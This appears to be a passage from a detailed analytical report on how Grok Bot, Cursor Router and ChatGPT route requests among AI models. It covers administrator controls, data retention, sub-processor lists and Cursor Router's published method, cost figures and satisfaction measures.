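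The speech functions also differ. Dictation turns speech into text, and a delay of a few seconds does little harm. A voice memo turns text into speech. A live call needs both, with replies fast enough to keep the conversation going, so a model that takes a minute to reply would be unsuitable, however good its answers. After a voice chat, the Bot may follow up in writing with next steps or results, so a fast model could handle the call and a larger one could do the work afterwards, although SpaceXSI doesn't describe such a division.

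SpaceXSI has its own models for these jobs. On 17 September it released Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, which turns speech into text, and on 14 October it released a new speech model, described in SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). These are likely candidates for Grok Bot's speech, but the instructions for its voice features don't identify the models. A user can change the voice, speed and language of a call.

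### One promotional video

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks a Bot for a 30-second promotional video with a script, a cover image and music. This request involves nearly every part of this path. In the table, "reported" includes statements by Musk and his staff as well as by news outlets.

| Step | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request | The app sends it to Cursor's servers | Nothing further | Nothing important |
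| Write the script | Cursor's servers choose the model | Opus 5.5 ran all Bots in October | Which model would write this script |
| Make the cover image | Bots make pictures on request | Midjourney is among the suppliers | When Grok Bot uses Midjourney and when Imagine |
| Make the video clips | Bots make short clips on request | No outside video supplier named | Which generator makes them |
| Make the music | No Suno connection described | Musk named Suno | Whether the connection works, and since when |
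| Record a narrator | Bots can send voice memos | No supplier named | Whether a Bot can produce a narration track |
| Join the parts | The Bot has a computer with a command line | No editing method described | Which program it would use |
| Publish the video | Auto Review can stop risky actions | Nothing further | Which model does the reviewing |

The steps depend on one another, which a rule of one supplier per medium does not account for. The language model that writes the script also writes the descriptions for the image, video and music generators, so the choice of text model affects the quality of every other part. If it writes only "a bicycle" when the shop sells only cargo bikes, Midjourney will produce a good image of the wrong kind of bicycle.

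The parts also have to match. If Imagine makes the clips and Grok Bot has the same 15-second limit that developers have, the video needs at least two clips, or one clip and an extension. The cover could be a reference image for both segments, so that the bicycle in the video looks like the one on the cover. The music has to last 30 seconds and change mood where the script does. Either the model running the Bot or the user has to keep track of all this.

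### Specialist Bots and a manager

In November Musk advised people to create specialized Bots and put a manager Bot over them. The bicycle shop might then have one Bot for scripts, one for pictures, one for music, and a fourth to assign the work. Musk had promised in October that Grok Bot would find the best model for any task, but his November advice leaves the user to decide some of how the work is divided.

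Constellation Research had already listed specialists and a manager among the product's distinguishing features in August. In an earlier version of its instructions, SpaceXSI advised using a separate Bot for work with its own goal, tools, style, approval limits or schedule. It gave "Talent Scout" and "Expense Manager" as examples of good jobs, and warned that a job such as "General Helper" gives a Bot less guidance and makes its saved context harder to reuse. The current product has a primary Bot, which SpaceXSI describes as the user's main contact and the coordinator of the other Bots.

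Bots pass work to each other as messages. A message wakes the receiving Bot, which does its part and can reply later. In an example from SpaceXSI, one Bot collects the week's sign-up figures, a second drafts a campaign from them, and a third checks the draft against the figures before the user sees it. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) shows a similar exchange during a product launch, in which a research Bot asks for customer feedback to be included in the advertisements and a copywriting Bot writes the first draft.

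For the bicycle video, the picture Bot would have to send the cover directly to any Bot that must look at it, because Bots can pass only text to a group. SpaceXSI recommends a single owner for each stage, because parallel handoffs lead to duplicate work. Every reply counts toward the user's allowance, including replies between Bots. If a manager sends three assignments, receives three results and then reports to the user, the Bots have sent seven messages, where a single Bot might have sent one.

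Specialist Bots could be easier to route for, because their past requests help predict the next one. If a Bot only reproduces software bugs, for example, a router could make a good guess about its next request before reading it. But SpaceXSI hasn't disclosed whether the router takes a Bot's job or history into account. If it doesn't, naming a Bot "Illustrator" won't make the router more likely to send its image requests to Midjourney, though a specialist still benefits from clearer instructions and a more relevant memory.

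## What users and administrators can see and restrict

Grok Bot has no model picker. In early September, customers could still find out which model had answered a request, but by mid-November they couldn't. Administrators also lost the limited influence they had through a model allowlist, which specifies the models a team may use. Around the same time, they gained a way to inspect prompts before a model receives them and the option to keep all processing in the United States.

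### When the documentation changed

A 2 September copy of Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* contains an early version of the rules. Usage analytics then showed which model had served each request, "including failovers", and billing was based on that model. The mention of failovers suggests that Grok Bot already had fallback models. Cursor created a separate page for the security rules on 3 September, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a dated log of changes to Cursor's documentation.

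SpaceXSI still had the same rule on its version of the security page on 25 October but had put the opposite in its FAQ by 12 November. Grok Bot doesn't show which model handles a request, and the usage and spending views list the activity only as Grok Bot usage.

The allowlist rule also changed. In September, Grok Bot followed a team's allowlist by default, but Cursor didn't guarantee this, and administrators had to acknowledge during setup that Grok Bot might not follow the list. The wording was much the same on 25 October. A copy of Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ* from 2 November instead states that the allowlist does not govern Grok Bot. SpaceXSI's FAQ adds that a blocklist doesn't either.

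| Subject | Rule on 25 October | New rule | Earliest copy with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind a request | Usage analytics name it | Usage views show only "Grok Bot usage" | 12 November |
| Model allowlist | Honored by default, without a guarantee | Does not govern Grok Bot | 2 November |
| US-only data program | Does not apply by default | Covers Grok Bot for enrolled teams | 2 November |
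| Customer's own check on prompts | Not available | Inference hooks, in beta | 31 October |

The changes may be somewhat older than the last column shows, because the October copy comes from SpaceXSI's site and some later copies come from Cursor's, and the two sites may not have changed on the same day.

Musk's announcement of 7 October doesn't explain well why the model names were removed when they were, since the old rules were still up 18 days later. The FAQ's answer about picking a model does repeat Musk's standard of the best outcome almost word for word, and a copy of SpaceXSI's FAQ from 23 October didn't have that question. Whoever wrote the answer probably had the announcement in mind, but that doesn't show that the announcement was the reason for removing the names.

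A change in billing is a likelier reason. On 23 October, the price of extra usage depended on the model. By 12 November, customers paid the same rate per token even if a task was routed to Opus 5.5. A customer who pays the same rate for every model doesn't need the model's name to check a bill. The August complaints about unexplained Claude charges may also have contributed. The documentation gives no reason for either change.

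Anyone who saved a copy of their team's usage records from October may have better evidence about the router than anything SpaceX has published.

Losing the allowlist mattered less, because a list that Grok Bot might ignore was never enough for a company with a legal duty to keep data away from a supplier. Still, teams that enabled Grok Bot in September accepted a notice that it might not follow their list. Teams with an allowlist now see a firmer notice when they enable Grok Bot, but the documentation doesn't mention a second notice for teams that had already enabled it, so some of them may still think the list has an effect.

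### Privacy Mode and zero data retention

Privacy Mode is a Cursor setting that keeps customer data out of model training. A team's setting applies to all its members, and if Cursor's servers can't verify the setting, Cursor doesn't train on the data. An older version, Privacy Mode (Legacy), doesn't work with Grok Bot, which has to store data in the cloud.

Zero data retention means that the companies supplying the models don't keep prompts or outputs, under agreements they already had with Cursor. SpaceXSI's system diagram shows this as conditional on Privacy Mode being on, but the text further down the page omits the condition. It would be prudent to assume that it applies.

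An exception also lets suppliers run classifiers that look for abuse or safety problems and store flagged data for investigation. The security page sets no time limit on that storage. This is more likely to affect a security team that asks a Bot to analyze malware than a business that uses one to plan menus.

Zero data retention applies only to the suppliers. Cursor keeps each user's files and browser sessions on a persistent disk. After the service ends, it deletes or returns data within 30 days of a written instruction.

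It's unclear whether these terms cover Midjourney and Suno. The promise applies to "model providers", which could include companies that make pictures or songs. But it depends on Cursor's existing agreements, and Cursor's main business was a code editor. Retention terms can also depend on the model. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor listed Opus 5.5 as compatible with zero data retention when it added the model on 22 September. Three weeks earlier, Cursor had added another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, which an administrator had to approve before customers with Privacy Mode could use it.

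### Keeping data in the United States

Grok Bot's cloud computers run in the United States for everyone, but that alone doesn't determine where a model processes a prompt. Teams can enroll in Cursor's US-only program through their account team to keep inference (running the model), other processing and storage in the country. When Cursor first documented the program in July, the program added 10% to the price of eligible models and could take about two weeks to set up, according to Tech Dev Notes.

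The program also allows only eligible models, and choosing any other returns an error, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data governance*. Cursor describes this behavior for its products in general, but Grok Bot's router presumably has to follow the same limit to keep inference in the country. No other documented setting appears to restrict the router's options.

It wouldn't keep data away from Anthropic, because the July list of eligible models included Claude 4.6 and later, along with Grok 4.5 and several others. The list had no image or music generators. If that is still true, a Bot in an enrolled team shouldn't be able to use Midjourney or Suno.

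### The sub-processor list

A sub-processor is an outside company that handles customer data on behalf of a service provider. SpaceXSI says that only providers on Cursor's sub-processor list can process Grok Bot data, so the router can't choose a provider outside it. Customers can read the list but can't edit it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Cursor's privacy policy on where commercial customers can find the list.

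Anthropic is almost certainly on the list. In *Cursor*, Willison (2025) found it there in May 2025, along with OpenAI, Google's Gemini and xAI. In February 2026, Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory listed the same four as sources of its models. SpaceXSI's FAQ also mentions Opus 5.5.

Neither description includes Midjourney or Suno, but both are older than Grok Bot, and Cursor may have added the two companies since. A customer can find out by opening the list. The list is also useful for checking claims about which services Grok Bot uses. If Suno is missing, SpaceXSI's own rule means Grok Bot can't be sending it customers' requests for songs, regardless of what Musk said in October. Willison recommends reading such lists for this purpose, and once used one to confirm which search engine Anthropic's products relied on.

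A name on the list means only that the company may receive data. The list doesn't show which requests the company gets or how many. The company may also be hosting a model that another company made. In 2025, for instance, Cursor ran its own models on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks.

### Inference hooks

Enterprise customers can use inference hooks, a beta feature, to check every prompt before a model runs. Cursor sends each request to a security server operated by the customer or its security vendor, and signs it so the server can confirm where it came from. The server then allows or denies the request.

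Since each request includes whatever the Bot has gathered so far, a hook can catch a confidential file that the user never mentioned. New hooks start in Shadow mode, which records denials in the audit log without blocking anything, so the customer can see how much ordinary work a rule would stop. Hooks check only what goes into a model, so a company still needs Auto Review and its network rules to control what the Bot does next.

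A company that wants to avoid one supplier could have the server deny every request bound for Claude, for example, but only if the request names the model that is about to receive it. Otherwise, the server can judge only the content, and has to deny a sensitive request even when a permitted model would have handled it. SpaceXSI documents the request format separately, and an administrator should check there for a model name before relying on hooks to block a supplier.

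Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature of the same name for companies that use Claude directly. The feature sends the conversation transcript to the company's server and waits for a verdict. These companies have already accepted Anthropic as their supplier, so checking content is enough for them.

### A contract that forbids Anthropic

Suppose an engineering firm designs parts for a client whose contract forbids sending its drawings to Anthropic, but the firm wants to use Grok Bot for its other work.

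The firm can see from the sub-processor list that Anthropic may receive data, but it can't find out whether a particular request went to Claude, because the usage views no longer identify the model. An Enterprise customer can turn on Action Recording, which logs tool calls, commands, visited pages and work handed to other agents, but Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* didn't list the model among the recorded details on 31 October. The firm therefore can't prove to its client that no drawing reached Anthropic. In September it could have shown the client its usage records, though these would only have revealed a breach after it happened.

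On an Enterprise plan, the firm can leave Grok Bot off or enable it only for groups of employees who don't work on that client's parts. The second option works only if the drawings stay out of those employees' mailboxes and shared folders. A hook that denies any request containing the client's name or part numbers would add some protection, though it could miss a drawing that contains neither.

A firm on the self-serve Teams plan has far fewer options because the plan has no hooks and no switch to turn Grok Bot off. Grok Bot is on by default unless the team still uses Privacy Mode (Legacy). Without that mode, the firm has to trust its employees to keep the drawings out of Grok Bot.

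Neither the network policy nor Team Rules would keep prompts from reaching Claude. An Enterprise administrator can block Anthropic's website in the network policy, but that would only stop Bots from opening the website. The policy covers the Bot's cloud computer and connected apps, while prompts go to the model from Cursor's servers. Administrators can also write Team Rules, which every Bot has to follow, but a rule such as "never use Claude" wouldn't affect the choice of model, because Cursor's servers make that choice before the rule reaches any model.

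Coding work is a partial exception. Cloud Agents run under the team's existing Cloud Agent controls, so the allowlist presumably still applies. But the request reaches the Bot first, and the Bot may be running on Claude.

The remaining option is the account team, where SpaceXSI sends customers whose contracts restrict sub-processors. SpaceXSI doesn't promise that the team can exclude a supplier. The firm should ask whether the team can do so, and whether an exclusion would also cover Auto Review and any subagents, since the models behind those aren't public. The firm would need the answer in writing because it can't check the answer afterwards.

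A ban on Midjourney would be much easier to follow than a ban on Claude. If Midjourney isn't on the sub-processor list, SpaceXSI's rule bars it from processing the firm's data. If it is on the list, employees can avoid it by not asking for pictures, since Bots create them only on request. They can't avoid Claude this way, because almost anything they ask a Bot to do requires a language model.

### Arguments for and against hiding the model

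The main argument for leaving the choice to Grok Bot is that most people don't want to make it. ChatPRD's August review praised the product for working simply "out of the box", and recommended other agents to people who like to adjust everything. The reviewer did object to the model's personality, which they called "Claude Slop", and couldn't switch to another one. (They had apparently recognized Claude's style weeks before Musk named it.)

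SpaceXSI also gains the freedom to change suppliers. In September, the research firm IDC (2026) expected OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor to make Cursor more dependent on Anthropic. Grok Bot's documentation doesn't guarantee a fixed set of suppliers, so SpaceXSI could replace Claude overnight without breaking a promise or requiring customers to change any settings. This also benefits customers if the replacement is as good.

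A customer who can't see which model ran can't reproduce a result. Suppose a Bot sorts job applications every Monday and starts rejecting twice as many in its ninth week. The applicants may have been weaker that week, or a different model may have applied the same instructions more strictly. The employer can test the second explanation only if it knows which model ran each time. An auditor trying to establish why one applicant was rejected would face the same problem.

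Cursor's users had already made this complaint about Auto, the editor's automatic setting. In the forum thread *Which Models used in Auto mode?*, one person said many users had unsuccessfully asked to see the selected model, and another wanted to block Grok. A staff member replied that Cursor didn't share the list of models and couldn't block individual models in Auto, and suggested picking a model by hand. Grok Bot's users can't pick the model for a Bot's own conversation.

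There are good arguments for choosing models automatically, but they don't justify hiding the model's name after the work is done. In September, Grok Bot recorded which model served each request, even though it had no picker and no fixed suppliers. Recording the name in a usage log doesn't force anyone to choose a model or commit SpaceXSI to using the same one tomorrow. SpaceXSI could meet most of the auditors' objections by restoring that record for administrators, even if ordinary users never saw it.

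## Cursor Router: a published method from the same group

Cursor launched Cursor Router, a model router for programmers, on 22 July 2026, three weeks before Grok Bot appeared, and has since published most of its method. The router works behind the Auto setting in Cursor's coding products and picks a model for each turn. No public source shows that Grok Bot uses Cursor Router to choose models for its Bots, but the same group runs both products, so the published method is the best available guide to the group's approach to routing.

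Cursor wrote at the launch that about 60% of the developers who use Cursor rely on a single model, so they pay the prices of the most capable models even for routine work. The router is meant to move that work to cheaper models without users noticing a difference.

O'Keefe and Volkov describe Cursor Router most fully in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, a research post that Cursor published after adding Claude Opus 5 to the router. Cursor Router routes first by difficulty, then by kind of work. A program named Compass estimates how likely the turn is to go well. Turns that look easy go to Grok, which is cheap to run. For the rest, the router picks the frontier model that has done best on similar work, within a limit on average spending.

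### The training data

Cursor built the router from records of its customers' work, a dataset of hundreds of thousands of turns across a range of models. For each turn, the dataset includes the information that would be available to a router before it chooses a model, such as the type of task, the tools the agent had just used and the wider context of the conversation.

Each record also has a cost and a performance signal. Cursor calculates the cost from the tokens used and the models' API prices. Some of these real conversations switched models partway, so the cost includes the cache misses that switching causes. The performance signal comes from what the user does next. Cursor treats moving on to another task as strong evidence of success, and correcting the agent as strong evidence of failure.

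Cursor could collect so much of this signal because nobody has to read or run the code to produce it. Cursor argues that ordinary tests are too small and too unlike daily work, and that they leave out the cost of changing models mid-conversation.

The dataset may have a weakness, though, because O'Keefe and Volkov don't explain who or what chose the model for each turn. If developers chose, they may have saved Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable for their hardest bugs. Fable could then have a lower success rate at debugging than Grok, even if it would have done better on every bug. Cursor may have avoided this problem by assigning models at random, or reduced it by comparing only similar turns.

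### Compass and its threshold

Compass gives each turn a score between 0 and 1. O'Keefe and Volkov call this a complexity score, but they trained Compass to predict whether the user would be satisfied. They reason that users rarely ask for corrections after a simple task, such as making a commit (recording changes in a project's history), and ask for them more often after complex work.

O'Keefe and Volkov report that raising the "complexity score" threshold sends more turns to frontier models. If a high score meant a hard turn, as the name suggests, a higher threshold would send fewer. A high score must therefore mean an easy turn, so the score behaves like a predicted chance of success, and turns that fall below the threshold get the stronger model.

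In an invented example, a request to make a commit scores 0.96, a request to write a test scores 0.86, and a request to find an occasional crash scores 0.70. A threshold of 0.8 upgrades only the crash request. Raising it to 0.9 also upgrades the test request, which costs more and may give a better result.

When Cursor tested Compass on live traffic, 96% of the turns it rated most likely to succeed got a positive signal, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely to succeed. Compass's ratings therefore distinguished safer turns from riskier ones. A better model could have improved at most 4 in 100 turns in the top group, but up to 29 in 100 in the bottom group.

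Even in the bottom group, however, most users seemed satisfied, so upgrading all of those turns will often mean paying for help that wasn't needed. O'Keefe and Volkov report only these two rates in the text and don't give the size of either group. The turns near the threshold affect the bill most, and we can learn little about them from the two extremes.

A low score can also have causes other than difficulty. "Make the home page look friendlier" is easy to program but likely to lead to a correction, because the model doesn't know what the user has in mind. A frontier model may guess no better than Grok. Compass doesn't take the choice of model into account, so it can predict trouble without predicting whether another model would avoid it. Cursor addresses that question in the next step.

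### Matching harder turns to models

When Compass sends a turn onward, the router labels it by domain, task and modifiers. The domain is the part of the software involved, such as the frontend (what users see) or a database schema. The task is what the developer wants, such as fixing a bug, running a command or writing a test. Modifiers describe other features of the turn that may change which model does best, such as whether the edit is small and well defined or mostly visual.

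If a developer reports that a shop's Pay button is off the screen on small phones, the domain is frontend, the task is fixing a bug, and the modifier is visual-heavy. The router can then compare how the models have done on turns with those labels. O'Keefe and Volkov found that no model was best at everything.

| Model | Maker | Work it did especially well in Cursor's data |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | SpaceX | Broad routine work, Git commands, general database operations |
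| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Planning, understanding a codebase, some implementation |
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | Running and deploying software, database queries, making code faster |
| Claude Fable | Anthropic | Debugging, visual implementation |

The Pay button would probably go to Fable if the budget allowed it. O'Keefe and Volkov give no scores to support these descriptions, so a reader can't tell how far Fable leads at debugging.

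A frontier model becomes eligible for a task label only if Cursor is roughly 75% confident that it does better than the cheap model on that kind of work. The test is one-sided, so it checks only whether the frontier model is better.

The lead this requires shrinks as the amount of data grows. Suppose users were satisfied with 80% of Grok's turns on some label, and Cursor has 1,000 turns from Grok and 1,000 from a rival. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, the rival needs a success rate of about 81.2%. With only 100 turns from each, it needs nearly 84%. At the 95% confidence level often used in scientific papers, the rival would need about 83% in the larger sample.

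The 75% standard is lenient, because a model exactly as good as Grok has a one-in-four chance of passing by luck. If three such models competed on 20 labels, about 15 of the 60 comparisons would wrongly make a model eligible. The standard may still be sensible, since a false positive wastes some money, while a stricter test would leave more users with a weaker model. The larger risk is that the router then favors the biggest measured gains, which tend to be exaggerated in noisy data. Testing the finished router on new traffic would show the effect on the total, but not which labels were wrong.

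The rule also favors Grok in a tie, which is reasonable because Grok is cheaper for the same result. But O'Keefe and Volkov don't report whether they tried another company's cheap model in its place.

### Dividing the budget

An optimizer then decides how often Cursor should use each eligible model. This program searches for the mix with the largest expected performance gain while keeping the average cost per turn within a budget. It accounts for how common each kind of work is.

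In an example with invented numbers, 300 hard turns have an average budget of $0.20 each, or $60 in total. Model A costs $0.15 per turn and gains 4 points over Grok, meaning it satisfies four more users in every 100. Model B costs $0.40 per turn and gains 9 points.

Using B for everything would cost $120, twice the budget, while using A would cost $45 and leave $15 unspent. Each turn moved from A to B adds $0.25, so the spare $15 covers 60 such turns. The best mix is therefore 240 turns on A, for $36, and 60 on B, for $24. The average gain is (240 × 4 + 60 × 9) ÷ 300, or 5 points.

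Spending the whole $60 on B would cover only 150 turns. Even if Grok handled the other 150 for free, the average gain would be 4.5 points. The cheaper upgrade is worth having because the budget can cover more turns with it.

Over 300 turns, a 5-point gain means 15 more satisfied users than with Grok, compared with 12 more if A had handled every turn. The first 12 cost $3.75 each, and the last three cost $5 each, or $15 in total. A team that thinks $5 is too much for one more satisfied user should choose a smaller budget.

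In practice, it matters which 60 turns go to B, and the labels help the router choose them. If 60 of the 300 turns are debugging, where B gains 17 points, and B gains 7 on the other 240, its average gain is still 9. If the router gives B exactly the debugging turns and A still gains 4 on the rest, the overall average gain rises from 5 points to 6.6 at the same cost.

Cursor sets a Compass threshold and a budget for each mode. Auto Balance keeps more turns on Grok and gives the optimizer a smaller budget, while Auto Intelligence gives it a larger one. With a budget of $0.30 per turn in the first version of the example, the optimizer could send 180 turns to B, and the average gain would be 7 points.

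The budget applies to an average, so it doesn't cap any single turn. A team that mostly does hard debugging may well pay more than the average.

### Savings and their baselines

Cursor tuned the thresholds and budgets on one part of its data and checked the chosen settings on turns it had set aside. It then compared them with other settings in A/B tests on live traffic. At launch, Cursor reported that these tests had covered millions of requests. The savings account for the cost of cache misses.

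| Mode | Baseline | Saving at launch | Later saving | Satisfaction in the later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Claude Fable | About 60% | 68% | Above Fable |
| Balance | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 36% | 41% | Above Opus 4.8 |

O'Keefe and Volkov describe the later savings as further reductions of 18% and 8%, which are percentages of the already reduced cost. Balance, for example, went from about 64% of the cost of Opus 4.8 to 59%, a drop of 8%.

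Intelligence is more expensive than Balance. The 68% and the 41% can't be compared directly because they have different baselines. According to Cursor, an average commit at launch cost $4.63 with Balance, $6.76 with Intelligence, $7.34 with Opus 4.8 and $12.69 with Fable 5. Intelligence cost only 8% less per commit than Opus 4.8, although Cursor reported about 15% higher satisfaction. A team that had been using Opus for everything would have saved much less with Intelligence than the headline percentage.

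Intelligence cost 47% less than Fable per commit, compared with 60% less in the main comparison. Balance's saving over Opus 4.8 was nearly the same on both measures, at 37% per commit and 36% in the main comparison. Programmers using Intelligence may have needed more turns to finish a commit, about a third more if the 60% is a saving per turn. Or Fable's users may have made smaller commits, since Cursor doesn't say whether it assigned people at random for this measure.

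In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Eisele wants to compare the cost of reaching a change the programmer can accept, because repeated corrections can use up the money a cheaper model saves. Cost per commit is fairly close to this measure, but it leaves out the time the programmer spends on corrections, and a commit can contain bad code.

In a two-week trial with business customers, Cursor estimated that three large accounts, with thousands of users, saved 30% to 50% compared with sending everything to Opus 4.8. It calculated the Opus cost by pricing the traffic the accounts had produced with the router at Opus rates, rather than by running the same work on Opus. Opus might have needed fewer tokens or follow-ups, which would make the real saving smaller, or it might have needed more. The A/B tests are better evidence because they measured what each option cost in use.

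Opus 4.8 was also becoming outdated as a baseline. Cursor had added Opus 5 to the router by the time O'Keefe and Volkov wrote, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. O'Keefe and Volkov don't compare the router with using Opus 5 for everything. Some of the improvement since July may also come from Opus 5 itself rather than better routing.

### Satisfaction as a measure of quality

Cursor's performance signal counts a turn as a success even when the user moved on after missing an error. Programmers can see at once that a button is in the wrong place, but a security hole or a fault that appears only under heavy traffic can go unnoticed for months.

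This can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose 90 of 100 users move on after a cheap model's answer, but 10 of them have missed a bug. With an expensive model, 88 move on and 2 have missed a bug. The cheap model scores higher on Cursor's measure, 90 to 88, but the expensive one produced more good answers, 86 to 80. A router that learned from this signal would choose the cheap model and appear to save money with no loss of quality.

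The signal can be wrong in other ways. Someone who gives up on the agent, fixes the code by hand and then asks for something else looks satisfied, and someone who changes their mind about a feature looks like they're correcting a mistake. These errors matter less if they affect all models equally. Missed bugs probably don't affect all models equally, because a weaker model is likely to introduce more of them.

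Cursor's second measure is the keep rate, the share of agent-written code that remains in the project over time. It can catch some of what the first measure misses, since a programmer who finds a bug a week later will usually rewrite the code. In the forum announcement, Cursor reported no drop in the keep rate during the trial but published no figures. The keep rate still misses bugs that nobody finds, because the faulty code stays in the project and counts in the model's favor.

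O'Keefe and Volkov mention only the user's next step as the basis for training Compass and comparing models. Their results are good evidence that programmers were about as satisfied with the router as with a frontier model, but weaker evidence that the code was as good.

### Modes and billing

Users choose among Cost, Balance and Intelligence, but can't choose the model for an individual request without leaving Auto. Cost uses Cursor's older Auto method, according to Cursor's documentation, so Compass and the optimizer apply only to the other two. Cursor estimated at launch that Balance and Intelligence would cost about twice as much as Cost on average, and up to four times as much.

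Cursor made Balance the default for new users, and at least one existing customer found that Auto had switched to it. In a reply to Cursor's announcement, the customer, who had understood Auto to mean a low flat rate, was surprised to see frontier prices and warned that others would get unexpected bills. On 24 August, according to Tech Dev Notes, Cursor also ended the separate flat pricing for Cost and began charging list price in all three modes for whichever model the router chose. Enterprise customers kept fixed rates for Cost until 7 September.

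Another customer asked whether the router tries to keep one model during a conversation to reuse cached text. A Cursor employee replied that Auto had still produced significant savings in testing after cache misses, but didn't say whether the router tries to avoid switching. Compass and the labels use recent conversation as input, so the router could have learned to switch less often, but O'Keefe and Volkov don't describe an explicit rule for this.

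Cursor also says Intelligence delivers 20% to 30% higher quality "by picking among first-party models in the pool". Taken literally, this would exclude Claude and GPT, which contradicts the research post. The wording may be a mistake or may describe a later version of the mode. The page has no date.

### What administrators control

Cursor turned the router on by default for Teams plans and off by default for Enterprise plans, and it hasn't offered Balance or Intelligence on individual plans. Administrators can enable the router for a whole team or for particular groups, remove up to two of the modes and set the default. If an employee belongs to groups with different settings, the most permissive setting applies, according to Cursor's *Manage your team*. A company that limits its contractors to Cost should therefore check that none of them also belongs to a group with Intelligence.

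Administrators can also enforce Auto for everyone. Soft enforcement starts each new chat on Auto but lets the user switch to a particular model, while hard enforcement locks the model picker.

Enterprise customers can block individual models, and the router uses a permitted one where it can. Grok Bot doesn't apply these blocks. Customers can't block Grok and keep the router, though. Cursor required Grok 4.5 at launch, and a later help page lists Grok 4.6 as the required model. The router needs Grok as its cheap model for easy turns and as the baseline against which Cursor measures every other model's gain.

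Cursor also recommends allowing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Blocking one of them lowers routing quality, and blocking both disables the router. OpenAI announced in August that it would not give Cursor any future models, so the router's OpenAI options would get older even while the contract continued. If Cursor also loses OpenAI's current models, a company that blocks Anthropic may not be able to use the router.

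A company that forbids Grok already can't use Cursor's Auto mode. In the forum thread *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, one user said they couldn't use Auto because Grok wasn't on their employer's list of approved models. They wanted to give Auto a list of allowed models. A Cursor employee agreed that this made sense but said Auto didn't support such a list for individual users.

The router hides the name of the chosen model unless an administrator decides to display it. Cursor says it does this so that people judge the result on its merits and not by the model's reputation. The reason has some merit, especially because Cursor measures quality by people's reactions. A programmer who knows that Fable wrote the code may look less hard for mistakes, or may be more annoyed to find one.

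### Complaints that the router always picks Grok

Some users who could see which model the router chose reported that it was nearly always the same one. One customer started the thread *Auto router broken, ONLY ever picks Grok 4.5* after trying large prompts, small prompts and planning in all three modes and getting Grok 4.5 every time. The customer found it suspicious that the router chose a model from the company that was buying Cursor.

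A Cursor employee replied that this was not a bug, that the three modes had no effect on that customer's plan, and that Grok 4.5 was often the right choice for the task and the capacity available. O'Keefe and Volkov's description doesn't mention capacity. If capacity also influences the router for teams, the same request could go to a different model during a busy period.

Another customer then wrote that everyone in their company got Grok 4.5 at a high effort setting in every mode, even though they had an Enterprise account, where the modes should work. They said this was using up their budget much faster than the old Auto had.

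The published method would often choose Grok even if it worked perfectly. It sends easy turns to Grok, and presumably also hard turns on which no other model has passed the 75% test. If an administrator had blocked most of the other models, it would choose Grok more often still. But a whole company getting only Grok, even in Intelligence, doesn't fit Cursor's description of a mode that gives harder work to frontier models. The cause could be a fault, a setting or a choice by Cursor, and the thread doesn't show which.

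Cursor could resolve much of this suspicion by publishing the share of turns each model receives in each mode. The savings depend on that share. SpaceX's financial interest in the result also depends on it, because SpaceX doesn't have to pay a competitor for turns that stay on Grok.

### Whether Grok Bot's router works this way

There are some reasons to suspect a connection. Cursor's servers choose the models for both products, and Musk's plan to route Grok Bot's questions by difficulty resembles what Compass does. Connecting the two would probably be easy, because programmers who build agents with Cursor's development kit can select Cursor Router by entering "auto-smart" as the model name.

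The August usage records also suggest a link to Cursor Router, since they include Grok 4.6, which Cursor lists as required for it, and Claude Opus 5, which is listed as recommended. But these were SpaceX's and Anthropic's recent models at the time, so a different router could easily have used the same pair.

The evidence against a direct connection is somewhat stronger. O'Keefe and Volkov never mention Grok Bot. Neither Cursor's overview of Grok Bot nor SpaceXSI's answer about how Grok Bot picks a model mentions Cursor Router. In October, a Grok Bot team member said that Opus 5.5 powered every Bot, which is hard to reconcile with a method that sends the easy turns to Grok. The only documented overlap is indirect, through Cloud Agents, whose default model can be Auto.

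SpaceX could also have kept the general method and retrained it on Grok Bot's traffic. The router would then need new labels, since "database schema" is little help in sorting requests to book a restaurant or answer a customer. Cursor learned its labels from developers' requests, and Grok Bot has had enough users since August for SpaceX to learn a different set from theirs.

The satisfaction signal would be harder to replace. A programmer in a coding session usually responds within minutes, but a Bot's routine may run overnight, and the user's next message may be about something else. Silence could mean that the work was good or that nobody looked at it. Grok Bot has other signals that Cursor's editor lacks. For example, Bots normally leave outgoing emails as drafts, so SpaceX could measure how much users change them before sending.

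## ChatGPT's router: automatic choice for a mass audience

OpenAI tried automatic model choice on a much larger audience nearly a year before Cursor Router appeared. It added a router to ChatGPT when it released its GPT-5 models on 7 August 2025, and that September it reported that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. By mid-September 2026, it had stopped automatically sending harder questions to a stronger model on all its plans for individuals, starting with the free and cheapest ones.

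### A fast model and a reasoning model

GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted mainly of a fast model and a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long internal text before it replies, so it takes longer and uses more tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists four signals the router used to choose between them: the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer would need tools, and what the user explicitly asked for. Writing "think hard about this", for example, counted as asking for the reasoning model. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over.

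OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers proved correct. Measuring correctness can catch errors that users miss, which Cursor's satisfaction signal can't do. Manual switches are weaker evidence because only paying subscribers had a model picker at launch, so OpenAI probably got little switching data from free users. People may also have switched to Thinking because they were curious about it, not because they were unhappy with an answer.

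The router's choice of model could affect whether an answer was correct. In OpenAI's tests on short factual questions without web access, GPT-5 Thinking got 55% right and the fast model got 46%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the router as a convenience, since people would no longer need to choose the "right" model. The company also planned to combine the two models into one "in the near future", which would have made the router largely unnecessary.

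### Launch week

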